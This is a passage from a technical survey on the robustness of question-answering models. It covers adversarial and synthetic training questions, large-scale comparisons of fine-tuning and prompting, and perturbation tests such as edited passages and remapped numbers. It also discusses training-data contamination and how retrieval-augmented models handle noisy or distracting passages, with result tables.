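Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, showed crowdworkers passages from SQuAD. A worker wrote a question and highlighted its answer, and a model trained on SQuAD then answered it. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's at an F1 above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The work cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

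They then trained new models on 10,000 questions of each kind, and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows average F1 for RoBERTa over ten runs:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Questions that fooled RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
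| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on adversarial questions greatly improved scores on other adversarial questions. The gain on DROP is partly of this kind, because DROP was also built by using BiDAF to reject easy questions. On Natural Questions, which was collected without such a model, RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from training on questions that fooled BiDAF but lost 1.2 from training on those that fooled RoBERTa. When workers have to fool a stronger model, they must write less typical questions, and training on these helps less with ordinary ones. Mixing adversarial questions with the full SQuAD training set avoided the loss on SQuAD.

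Some of the questions' difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with new random seeds, it correctly answered about 19% of the questions that the original copy had always got wrong.

SQuAD's questions came from different workers at a different time, which makes this comparison imperfect. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) instead assigned workers at random to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA or to write questions with no model present. All groups saw the same passages, and workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

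For each passage, the researchers selected equal numbers of questions of three kinds: ordinary ones, ones that had fooled BERT, and a random sample of those written in an attempt to fool it. The table gives the EM of RoBERTa-large after training on about 11,300 of each:

| Training questions | Bartolo's RoBERTa set | DROP | BioASQ | NewsQA | SearchQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
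| Ordinary | 12.8 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 24.9 | 47.9 |
| Random sample of attempts | 21.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 48.1 |
| Successful attempts only | 21.9 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on adversarial questions again helped on adversarial test sets but usually hurt elsewhere. BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, and on six of them by more than 10 EM points. Training only on successful attempts to fool a model gave worse results than training on a random sample of all attempts on each of the five MRQA datasets in the table.

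One explanation is the mix of questions. BERT was good at finding dates and people, so workers trying to fool it had reason not to ask about them. Questions beginning with "when" appeared 148 times in the ordinary development set and 50 times among the successful attacks. Numerical reasoning was more common among the attacks, which fits the gain on DROP. The workers' incentives thus created a new shift between the training questions and the ones people ordinarily ask.

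### Synthetic adversarial questions

Bartolo and others later combined adversarial collection with question generation. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) trains a model on the 30,000 adversarial training questions and 10,000 questions from SQuAD, then uses it to generate many more.

Round-trip filtering suits this purpose poorly because it removes questions that are hard for a model. The researchers therefore had six question-answering models answer each generated question. They kept the original answer if at least five models agreed with it. Otherwise, they replaced it with an answer that at least two models shared, and discarded the question only if no two models agreed. After training on the relabelled data alone, RoBERTa-large scored 44.6 F1 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, compared with 40.3 after strict filtering.

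The final model, SynQA, trained first on 314,811 generated questions about SQuAD passages and then on SQuAD and the human adversarial questions. A second version also used 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages. The table shows RoBERTa-large's F1, along with how often new crowdworkers could fool each model:

| Training data | Fooled RoBERTa | NewsQA | TriviaQA | SearchQA | Natural Questions | Workers' success rate |
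|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 57.5 | 69.0 | 20.8 | 58.5 | 20.7% |
| With human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 25.5 | 68.7 | 17.6% |
| SynQA | 58.0 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 29.5 | 68.7 | 8.8% |
| SynQA with other Wikipedia passages | 57.8 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 34.3 | 68.8 | 12.3% |

Training on generated questions halved the rate at which workers fooled the model. It also raised scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets tested, though one of the twelve was SQuAD itself. Adding the extra Wikipedia passages improved scores on NewsQA and SearchQA, but it lowered the TriviaQA score by about 5 points and made the model easier to fool than the SynQA model.

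The human adversarial questions also look more useful here than in Kaushik and colleagues' study, most clearly on Natural Questions. But here they were added to SQuAD, and there was no comparison with SQuAD plus 30,000 new ordinary questions, so the gain could come partly from having more data.

The method reduces the need for human-written questions but does not eliminate it. A question-answering model trained only on generated questions, without relabelling, scored 21.2 points lower on the questions that had fooled BERT than a model trained on SQuAD and human-written adversarial data.

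### Language models as question writers

Large language models have made it much easier to generate questions because one model can carry out all the steps. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) has GPT-4 write a question and answer, then answer the question again without seeing its first answer, and keeps the pair only if the two answers agree. This removes inconsistent examples, but not those where GPT-4 makes the same misreading both times.

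Recent work applies the approach to specialized fields. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated and filtered question-answer pairs from German statutes, and report that models trained on them did significantly better than the unadapted models on German legal questions. *It's All Training* (2026) turned a small collection of telecommunications documents into about 460 million tokens of questions and exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the models' answers to 50 telecom questions. The adapted model averaged 67.8 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for a model adapted only with Wikipedia material and 27.8 for the baseline. The difference between the two adapted models is uncertain because the test had so few questions and a language model graded the answers.

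Generated text can be too uniform. In 2020, Shakeri and colleagues found that searching for the most probable output produced many repeated questions, so they instead sampled each word from up to 20 likely candidates. Sampling varies the wording, but a language model may still repeat the same few topics and question types.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) tested how the variety of generated training data affects question answering. Models trained on more varied generated data had a lower loss on test questions, but models trained on real data did better than all of them.

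Training on model-written answers can also make a model's output more uniform. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news. The model scored 0.30 on a measure of variety in meaning after fine-tuning on real news summaries, and 0.07 after fine-tuning on model-generated ones. Summaries differ from short answers, but if a model that writes training questions lost variety in the same way, its questions would miss parts of the target domain.

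Using several language models may not solve the problem. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten models repeatedly drew their analogies from the same narrow set of subjects. Methods for increasing variety had limited effects and often made the analogies worse.

A program can instead plan the variety in advance. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) does this for search queries, with a method called SYNTRA. A language model first lists specific items in a document and several attributes that a query could have, with a set of options for each attribute. The program then combines one item with one option for each attribute, and the language model writes a query to fit each combination. With three attributes of three options each, a single item would allow 27 combinations.

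A small search model adapted with SYNTRA to 24 datasets in 15 domains outperformed the same model trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries, in every published comparison. The relative gains were 32.4% on a legal dataset and 36.0% on a scientific one. These results measure document retrieval, not question answering. The baseline was not trained on synthetic data from the target domains, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of planned variety from that of training on target text.

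## Comparing training methods and prompting across hundreds of models

Most robustness studies compare one new method with a few baselines, using their own choice of models and test sets, which makes it hard to rank methods across studies. In 2022, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models on the same 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. The models are now old, but the study compares ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial training and prompting directly.

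### The models and the tests

The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters and came from eleven families, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and OPT. All the training examples came from SQuAD, and the in-distribution score was for its development questions. The out-of-distribution score was the average F1 on 15 other datasets, the four SQuAD-Shifts sets and eleven from the MRQA contest. The researchers fitted the trend line to the logit-scaled scores of fully fine-tuned models and measured how far other models lay above it.

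| Way of adapting a model | What changes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning to mark answer spans | All parameters, plus a new answer layer | Defines the trend |
| FreeLB and R3F | The same, with noise in training | On the trend |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | A small share of the parameters | Same as tuning all parameters |
| Marking spans, 16 to 1,024 examples | All parameters, plus a new answer layer | Close to the trend |
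| Writing answers, 16 to 1,024 examples | Existing parameters only | Above the trend |
| In-context learning | Nothing; the prompt holds one or four solved examples | Well above the trend |
| Zero-shot use | Nothing; the prompt holds only the passage and question | Well above the trend |

### Architecture, size and robustness methods

Nearly every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among models fine-tuned to mark answer spans, encoders such as BERT, decoders such as GPT-2 and encoder-decoder models all showed the same relationship between SQuAD scores and scores on the other datasets. These families were pretrained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

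Model size had little effect either. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where pretraining text stays the same, the number of parameters was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) reports that, across pretrained models of five sizes, size barely changed average robustness in extractive question answering, although larger models were much more robust at judging whether a review is favourable. The amount of pretraining data made no significant difference in question answering.

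Models trained with FreeLB and R3F, the two methods meant to improve robustness, also stayed on the trend. So did models trained with LoRA or with adapters, which are small layers added to a frozen model. Earlier work had suggested that freezing most of a model's weights might make it more robust, but here it made no noticeable difference.

### Prompting and the trade-off

Zero-shot and in-context models were the clearest exceptions to the trend. Models fine-tuned on a few SQuAD examples to generate answers also lay above it, especially GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. These two have over a billion parameters and were the largest models in the few-shot fine-tuning tests, so their size or their architecture could be responsible.

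The GPT models' effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while their SQuAD scores improved. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model too specialized to its training task. But effective robustness also falls when scores on other datasets rise by less than the trend predicts.

The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD and the best in-context model had similar average scores on the 15 other datasets, although the fine-tuned model led by more than 10 points on SQuAD. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 93 on SQuAD and 70 elsewhere, and the in-context model scores 82 and 70. If fine-tuned models with 82 on SQuAD usually score 55 elsewhere, the in-context model's 70 gives it an effective robustness of 15 points. The two models would still answer questions about unfamiliar text equally well, and the fine-tuned one would do better on Wikipedia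 text.

Awadalla and colleagues recommend research into raising the SQuAD scores of in-context models while keeping them on the higher trend. The trend would then become an advantage, because these models would do better on new text than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

Their set-up may also have lowered the in-context models' scores. To fit the solved examples into the prompt, the researchers cut each test passage to its first 200 tokens. Passages in NewsQA and TriviaQA average about 30 sentences, so the cut probably removed some answers.

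### Exceptions and limits

Some datasets departed from the average pattern. On the new Wikipedia set, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains than usual, and most prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones, with the exceptions of GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. On DROP, which requires arithmetic, scores rose quickly only once a model passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. A single straight line fits that pattern poorly, so a model's effective robustness on DROP depends partly on its SQuAD score.

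The study uses only one source dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, and most results for fully fine-tuned models come from a single run. To check for chance variation, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large six times, and its average effective robustness barely changed. But an average over 15 datasets can hide larger changes on individual ones, such as those Hua and colleagues saw on TextbookQA. The few-shot and in-context results come from three runs each, except for the largest OPT model, which had one.

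The conclusion about robustness methods is the narrowest because it rests on two similar ways of adding noise, which the researchers tested only on encoder models. They did not test distractor sentences, counterfactuals or SWEP's learned noise. A plot of hundreds of models would not reveal a gain as small as SWEP's, which was about a quarter of a point above the trend in the earlier calculation. Counterfactual training moved models off the trend in the experiments by Paranjape and colleagues and by Sachdeva and colleagues.

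### Whether a method on the trend is still useful

A developer could reply that staying on the trend is good enough. Given the slope Miller and colleagues found for Amazon reviews, a method that adds one point on SQuAD should add about 1.4 points on the reviews. Taori and colleagues would count this gain as relative robustness, and people asking about products would get better answers.

The reply is sound for someone whose model and data are fixed, but such a method should be compared with every other way of raising the SQuAD score. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, switching from BERT-base to BERT-large raised the score more than adversarial training did, and combining the two worked best. If all these options lie on the trend, their SQuAD scores are enough to choose between them, with little need for tests on other domains. Showing that the method makes a model more robust requires evidence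 of a gain above the trend.

### Whether prompting deserves the credit

The measure may make prompted models look more robust than they are, because Shi and colleagues' objection about models with different training data applies here too. SQuAD is the in-distribution test for a model fine-tuned on it, but it is another unfamiliar dataset for a zero-shot model.

The closest parallel in their experiments is CLIP, a type of image model that learns from captioned pictures and can classify images without training on ImageNet. Earlier studies had reported that such models had much higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. This advantage shrank when the researchers also accounted for accuracy on images like those in CLIP's training data. Applying the same correction to language models would require a question-answering test that matches their pretraining text.

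*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) avoids part of the problem by giving both methods the same information. The study put controlled sets of facts either in a model's prompt or in its fine-tuning data, then tested what the model could infer. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. Generalization from fine-tuning improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt. These tests measure whether a model can draw new conclusions from given facts, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it reads text from a new domain.

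In in-context learning, wrong or noisy examples in the prompt can mislead the model. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies a remedy that needs no retraining. A transformer weights each part of its input by dividing a set of scores by a number $\tau$, the attention temperature, and applying a softmax. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 when $\tau$ is 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 when $\tau$ is 2.

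For a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its prompt, they prove that the expected error has the form

$$G(\tau)=\frac{a}{\tau^2}-\frac{b}{\tau}+c$$

When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the error is lowest at $\tau=2a/b$. Both depend on the model's weights and the test data, so the best temperature changes when the data shift. Calculating it in advance requires knowledge of the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown domain does not have. Demir and Doğan also report gains for GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on question answering with noisy examples.

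### Fine-tuning in later models

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested Mistral 7B with a few examples in its prompt. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from published research. For 14 pairs, at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% in-domain and lost at most 3 points on the new test set, but none of these pairs involved reading comprehension. No model, fine-tuned or prompted, scored above 90 F1 on reading comprehension and kept that score on new data.

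Among reading models with at least 85 F1 in-domain, the best score on NewsQA was 66.6, 24.9 points below that model's in-domain score. On Natural Questions, the best score was 66.5, a gap of 26.4 points. The gap was much smaller on Jia and Liang's AddSent test, where the best model scored 84.1, 9.7 points below its in-domain score. Models had become much better at ignoring distractors since 2017, but they still did poorly on other datasets.

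Recent evidence on whether fine-tuning reduces robustness is mixed, and much of it comes from tasks related to question answering. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that language models grade texts in a new domain better without fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on data from outside that domain. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model slightly improved its judgments of conciseness and readability but worsened its judgments of factual accuracy.

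*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) found both gains and losses. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models to write questions that other models answer in order to extract facts from a document. The table shows F1 on three datasets outside the training domain:

| Dataset | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocEE (long documents) | 46.5 | 55.3 | 49.2 | 56.7 |
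| MUC4 (news) | 57.5 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 59.9 |
| GENEVA (short texts) | 59.1 | 52.8 | 58.3 | 52.9 |

Fine-tuning made the questions narrower, which raised precision and lowered recall. This helped on long documents, where broad questions bring in many wrong answers, but hurt on GENEVA, where one role in an event often has several correct answers.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues on recognizing unanswerable questions is closer to reading comprehension. In it, fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the training dataset but slightly reduced it on others. Neither result shows that fine-tuning generally harms performance on other data, but both are reasons to test the original model on the target domain before replacing it with a fine-tuned one.

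### Edited passages and altered details

To test models on natural changes to passages, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used Wikipedia's edit history. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* describes how they replaced the passages of nine reading datasets with later revisions and kept questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. On SQuAD, sixteen fine-tuned encoder models, including BERT and RoBERTa, lost at most 1% of their F1.

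The researchers then searched for edits that had misled these models and gave the resulting 234 questions to large language models. They counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer:

| Model | Original passage | Edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 92.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 |

Edits that misled the older models also misled newer ones. The drops in performance are larger than ordinary edits would cause, because the researchers chose edits that had already caused errors. Some edits may also have left questions without a valid answer. When people checked 210 similar failures on SQuAD 2.0, they judged 14% invalid.

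The researchers also tested thirteen open models on seven other datasets without selecting for harmful edits. On average, the models lost 3.9% of their score on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP. The DROP figure may be too high because the program checked only that the passage still contained the answer's words, so it could miss a change to a number needed to calculate the answer.

The location of an edit mattered more than its purpose. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable SQuAD 2.0 examples that every encoder model still got right, but in only 34.5% of those that misled at least one. Copy editing contributed to more than 40% of the errors, more than any other kind of edit.

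Wu and colleagues also trained encoder models on real edits to SQuAD's training passages. DeBERTa-large's F1 on the selected questions rose from 78.5 to 81.5 with edited passages and fell from 92.5 to 91.8 with the originals. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, gained 4.3 points with edited passages but lost 7.0 with the originals. Training on synthetic changes to words and letters also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits. Artificial perturbations can therefore improve performance under a natural change, at least when the change is a small revision of the same kind of article.

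Larger language models also struggle with contrast sets, the small expert edits that usually change the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. On Quoref and ROPES, it answered whole sets of related questions correctly much more often than earlier models did. On BoolQ and DROP, it scored better on the original questions but did not improve similarly on whole sets. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help on any of the sets.

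A program can change the details of an arithmetic word problem and calculate the new answer exactly. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in school mathematics problems but kept the steps needed to solve them. They started from 1,885 problems in the GSM8K dataset that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly, and 732 altered versions passed their checks. GPT-OSS answered 87.8% of these correctly, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. On two sets of shorter problems, every model scored above 96%.

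The published drops of 12, 19 and 26 points on GSM8K are measured from a perfect score on the original problems, which only GPT-OSS had achieved. DeepSeek-R1's total on the full test implies that it answered between 82% and 88% of the 1,885 source problems correctly, and Gemma 4 answered between 80% and 86% correctly. If the 732 problems are typical of these, changing the numbers lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by about 1 to 7 points and Gemma 4's by about 6 to 12.

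More capable models can fail in the same way. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, report that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. They picked these problems as examples of failure, so the figures do not show how common such drops are. Across whole benchmarks, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions lowered scores significantly but left model rankings fairly stable.

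### When nobody knows the training data

Researchers can identify the question-answering data used to train a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, but they cannot do so for most current language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pretraining data can cover much of the internet and that companies often do not disclose their sources, which makes it harder to distinguish familiar domains from unfamiliar ones.

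*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination, or overlap between training and test data: exact copies of test questions, questions with the same meaning, and different questions from the same distribution, such as another random part of the same dataset. The third level matches what question-answering researchers call in-distribution training. SQuAD, NewsQA and BioASQ could thus all be in-distribution for the same language model.

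*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how test questions can enter training data through a benchmark's own files, collected automatically from the web, or through teaching materials and worked solutions. Developers also add question-answering datasets to the data that teach models to follow instructions. Flan-T5's instruction data, for example, included training examples from nearly every dataset in the contrast-set experiment. Removing exact copies of test questions is not enough, because reworded versions may remain.

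Contamination can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on both SQuAD and a medical dataset, but it has memorized the answers to 20% of the medical questions. Its medical score becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76, so its effective robustness appears 6 points too high. If it had memorized SQuAD answers instead, its SQuAD score would rise and it would appear less robust.

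Researchers cannot reliably detect such overlap from a model's behaviour. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a critical essay on AI, cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination and stages of training. Some studies simply assume that their test sets are out-of-distribution for the models they examine, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) does for its two test sets.

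Questions released after a model's training cutoff cannot have leaked into its training data. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares questions from 2023 with questions released after August 6, 2025, by which time the training data of all its models had ended. Because the new questions come without a passage, they mostly test whether a model can answer questions about recent events or indicates that it cannot. A test of reading would also need new passages. Benchmark developers can also keep test questions private or replace them regularly.

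When a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether it contains a test passage. In their study of how edits to Wikipedia affect reading, Wu and colleagues searched the available training text of eight models for the edited passages and found exact copies of 0.2% to 8.7% of them, depending on the model and dataset. They could then measure how far each passage had moved from the version in training, instead of assuming that it was unfamiliar. This method can't be applied to the leading commercial models unless their developers release the training data. The accuracy decline that Wu and colleagues found persisted when they asked the models to reason step by step.

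## Large language models that answer from retrieved passages

Many systems built on large language models search for passages before answering, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program called a retriever ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match the question. The language model then reads the top-ranked passages and writes an answer. If the retriever returns poor passages, the model faces a distribution shift even when the question is familiar.

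A sparse retriever such as BM25 scores each document by the words it shares with the question. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question $q$ and each document $d$ into vectors $E_Q(q)$ and $E_D(d)$, and typically ranks documents by the dot product $E_Q(q)\cdot E_D(d)$. A high-scoring passage is usually about the right subject but may not answer the question, as Dua and colleagues found when they examined their system's errors.

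### Where shift enters

The collection itself can change. A company may replace Wikipedia with its own manuals, and pages in any collection can become outdated.

The ranking can fail even if most of the documents stay the same. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) tested the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding on a collection of past conversations. Its ranking score fell from 0.362 to 0.223 after the researchers added greetings at a noise ratio of 5%. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear earlier in the top five.

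The passages can also contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) counts a claim as conflicting if at least one passage supports it and at least one contradicts it. For example, one passage may give 1816 as the year the University of Warsaw was established, while another gives a different year.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) shows how one distracting passage can change a model's answer. The researchers asked Falcon-3-3B, a small language model, "What movie has the song on the road again?" and gave it a passage explaining that Willie Nelson wrote the song for the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. The model answered correctly when a second passage listed other Nelson songs in films. When the second passage instead described a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model gave that film as its answer, although the correct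 passage was still there and the new one described the belief as false. Jia and Liang's AddSent test used a similar distraction.

If the search had returned only the second passage, the model would have had to answer from memory or decline to answer.

### Building the training examples

Developers can train a model on such failures through perturbation training in which $T$ replaces some of the retrieved passages. This has an advantage over adding noise to word embeddings because the altered inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Developers can take the bad passages directly from the retriever.

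Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, distinguish three kinds of bad passage, using the question of which Pink Floyd album features the song "Time":

- A noisy passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer, such as an overview of the band.
- An irrelevant passage is about something else, such as the band Nirvana.
- A counterfactual passage gives a false answer, such as the album *Wish You Were Here* instead of *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

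One training method replaces each retrieved passage with a bad one with probability $\tau$. It then trains the model to judge whether each passage is useful, noisy, irrelevant or false, and to answer the question correctly despite the bad passages. *OpenDecoder* (2026) instead replaces a fixed proportion of the passages, the lower-ranked half, with weaker or irrelevant ones. It can also shuffle the list so that the model does not rely on position.

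Choosing the target output is harder. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.4 and only one of five passages contains the answer. In 40% of the training examples, the program removes that passage but still trains the model to give the answer. This helps if the model can already produce the answer without the passage, but otherwise it trains the model to guess.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, therefore choose the target according to what the model knows. The table compares their targets with the usual ones:

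| Passages | Model's own knowledge | Usual target | Zhou and colleagues' target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contains the answer | Known or unknown | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| None contains the answer | Known | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| None contains the answer | Unknown | Correct answer | Refusal |

This approach requires estimating what the model knows. Zhou and colleagues do this by asking it each question repeatedly without passages and checking how often the answer is right.

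### The first experiments

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that a small amount of training could help. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on three datasets, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of two datasets whose questions require several steps of reasoning. For the multi-step questions, the model wrote intermediate questions and retrieved a passage for each.

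Each training passage was, with equal probability, the top Google result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The target was always the correct answer or next step. To limit guessing, the researchers kept only the Natural Questions items that a GPT-3 model could answer without a passage, although the smaller Llama 2 may not have been able to answer all of them.

They compared this mixture with training on top results alone and with training without passages. The table gives scores averaged over the three datasets and three runs:

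| Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Google result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Low-ranked Google result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Result for another question | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| Top result from ColBERTv2 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 56.6 |

Training on the mixture clearly beat training on top results in only one case, when the test passage came from another question. With such passages, the mixture-trained model scored about as well as a model trained and tested without passages, which averaged 48.7. On real search results, most of the benefit came from training with retrieved passages of either kind. That benefit carried over to passages from ColBERTv2, a dense retriever not used in training.

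The benefit was less clear on new datasets. Yoran and colleagues trained another version on the two multi-step datasets and tested it on Bamboogle (120 questions in this test) and Fermi (286 estimation problems). With top Google results, the model trained on the mixture scored 64.7 on Bamboogle, compared with 61.3 for the one trained on top results and 57.4 for the one trained without passages. But Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored 68.0 with four solved examples in its prompt. The comparison is uneven, though, because the trained models had only one example. On Fermi, the model trained on the mixture scored 29.2, below the 31.3 of the model trained without passages.

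Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, applied the worst-case idea to whole passages. They made four versions of each question: one with only a correct passage, and three that added a noisy, irrelevant or counterfactual passage. Their method, RAAT, calculates the model's loss on every version and trains mainly on the highest:

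$$\mathcal L_{\text{ada}}=\mathcal L_{\max}+0.1\,(\mathcal L_{\max}-\mathcal L_{\min})^2$$

If the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, the combined loss is 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8², or 1.264, where 0.8 is the difference between the largest and smallest losses. The second term discourages the model from doing well on one kind of passage and badly on another. A small added layer also learns to identify which version the model has been given.

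The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 4,500 questions from three datasets and tested it on 3,000 others from the same datasets. The table shows EM:

| Training | Correct passage only | With irrelevant passage | With noisy passage | With false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Correct passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
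| All four versions | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Compared with training on correct passages, RAAT raised average EM by 12.6 points. Training on all four versions without searching for the worst case gained 10.1 points, so the search added only 2.5. Training on all versions also gave the model four examples per question instead of one, which may be why the model's score rose even when there was no bad passage.

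RAAT did not make the model worse at using good passages. But the same program made the bad passages for both training and testing, and a correct passage was always present, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle new kinds of noise or a search that finds nothing useful.

### Choosing the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues looked for training passages that would mislead a model more often than ordinary search results do. They give a language model a question and one passage without the answer, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not help. The distracting effect of passage $p$ is the probability that the model fails to do so:

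$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

The candidate passages came from a dense retriever and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote passages that presented a wrong answer as a hypothesis, a possibility or a misconception. A modified version of the retriever looked for documents related to the question but not to its answer $a$, by replacing the question's vector with $E_Q(q)-\lambda E_D(a)$. No single source gave the most distracting passage for every question, and for about 48% of questions that passage came from a source other than the ordinary retriever with reranking, which uses another model to reorder the search results.

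Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 alongside a correct passage lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. The models tended to find the same passages distracting, which suggests that a training set built with one model could also help others.

The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions. Each example had five passages. Half the examples contained one correct passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had only distracting passages. The target was the correct answer in both cases. The table shows average accuracy on three datasets not used in training, separated by whether any test passage contained the answer:

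| Training passages | 3B, answer absent | 3B, answer present | 8B, answer absent | 8B, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 63.1 | 22.5 | 67.2 |
| Search results | 22.1 | 65.7 | 33.9 | 73.4 |
| Reranked search results | 21.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 74.1 |
| Most distracting passages | 34.7 | 68.2 | 42.4 | 72.6 |

The gains carried over to new datasets and were largest when the passages lacked the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at using good passages than the one trained on reranked results, by 3.9 points on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known subjects.

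Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the search succeeds. If $r$ is the share of questions for which it finds the answer, overall accuracy is

$$r\,A_{\text{present}}+(1-r)\,A_{\text{absent}}$$

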